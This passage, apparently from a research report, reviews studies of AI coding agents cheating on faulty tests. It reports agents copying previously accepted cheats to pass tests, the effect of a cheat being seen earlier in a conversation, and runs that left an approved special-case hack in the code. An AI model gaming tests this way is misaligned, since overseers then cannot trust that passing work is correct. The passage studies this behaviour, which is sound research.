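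Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite in another setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

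Neither Gray Swan nor Vaid measured cheating on large projects. The scenarios in Gray Swan's tracker are limited tasks, and each of Vaid's problems had one faulty test, where the experimenter had usually planted the first cheat. Their rates can't be extrapolated to a 30,000-line application, where a coding model makes thousands of decisions and may satisfy every test without deliberately cheating, as happened with most of the failing programs in SpecBench. Both also tested finished models, so they don't show how cheating develops while a model trains against a checker.

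In a real project, the existing code might act like the shared file in Vaid's experiments, because it shows what earlier reviewers accepted. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) tested this in 200 runs of Claude Code on a tiny repository with a contradictory test. In some runs, the repository already contained a special case added to pass another test, with a note that a reviewer had approved it. No run copied this approach, but in the 80 runs where the old special case was still in the code, no run removed it either. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer as the one model that never cheated in Vaid's experiments, so other models might behave differently.
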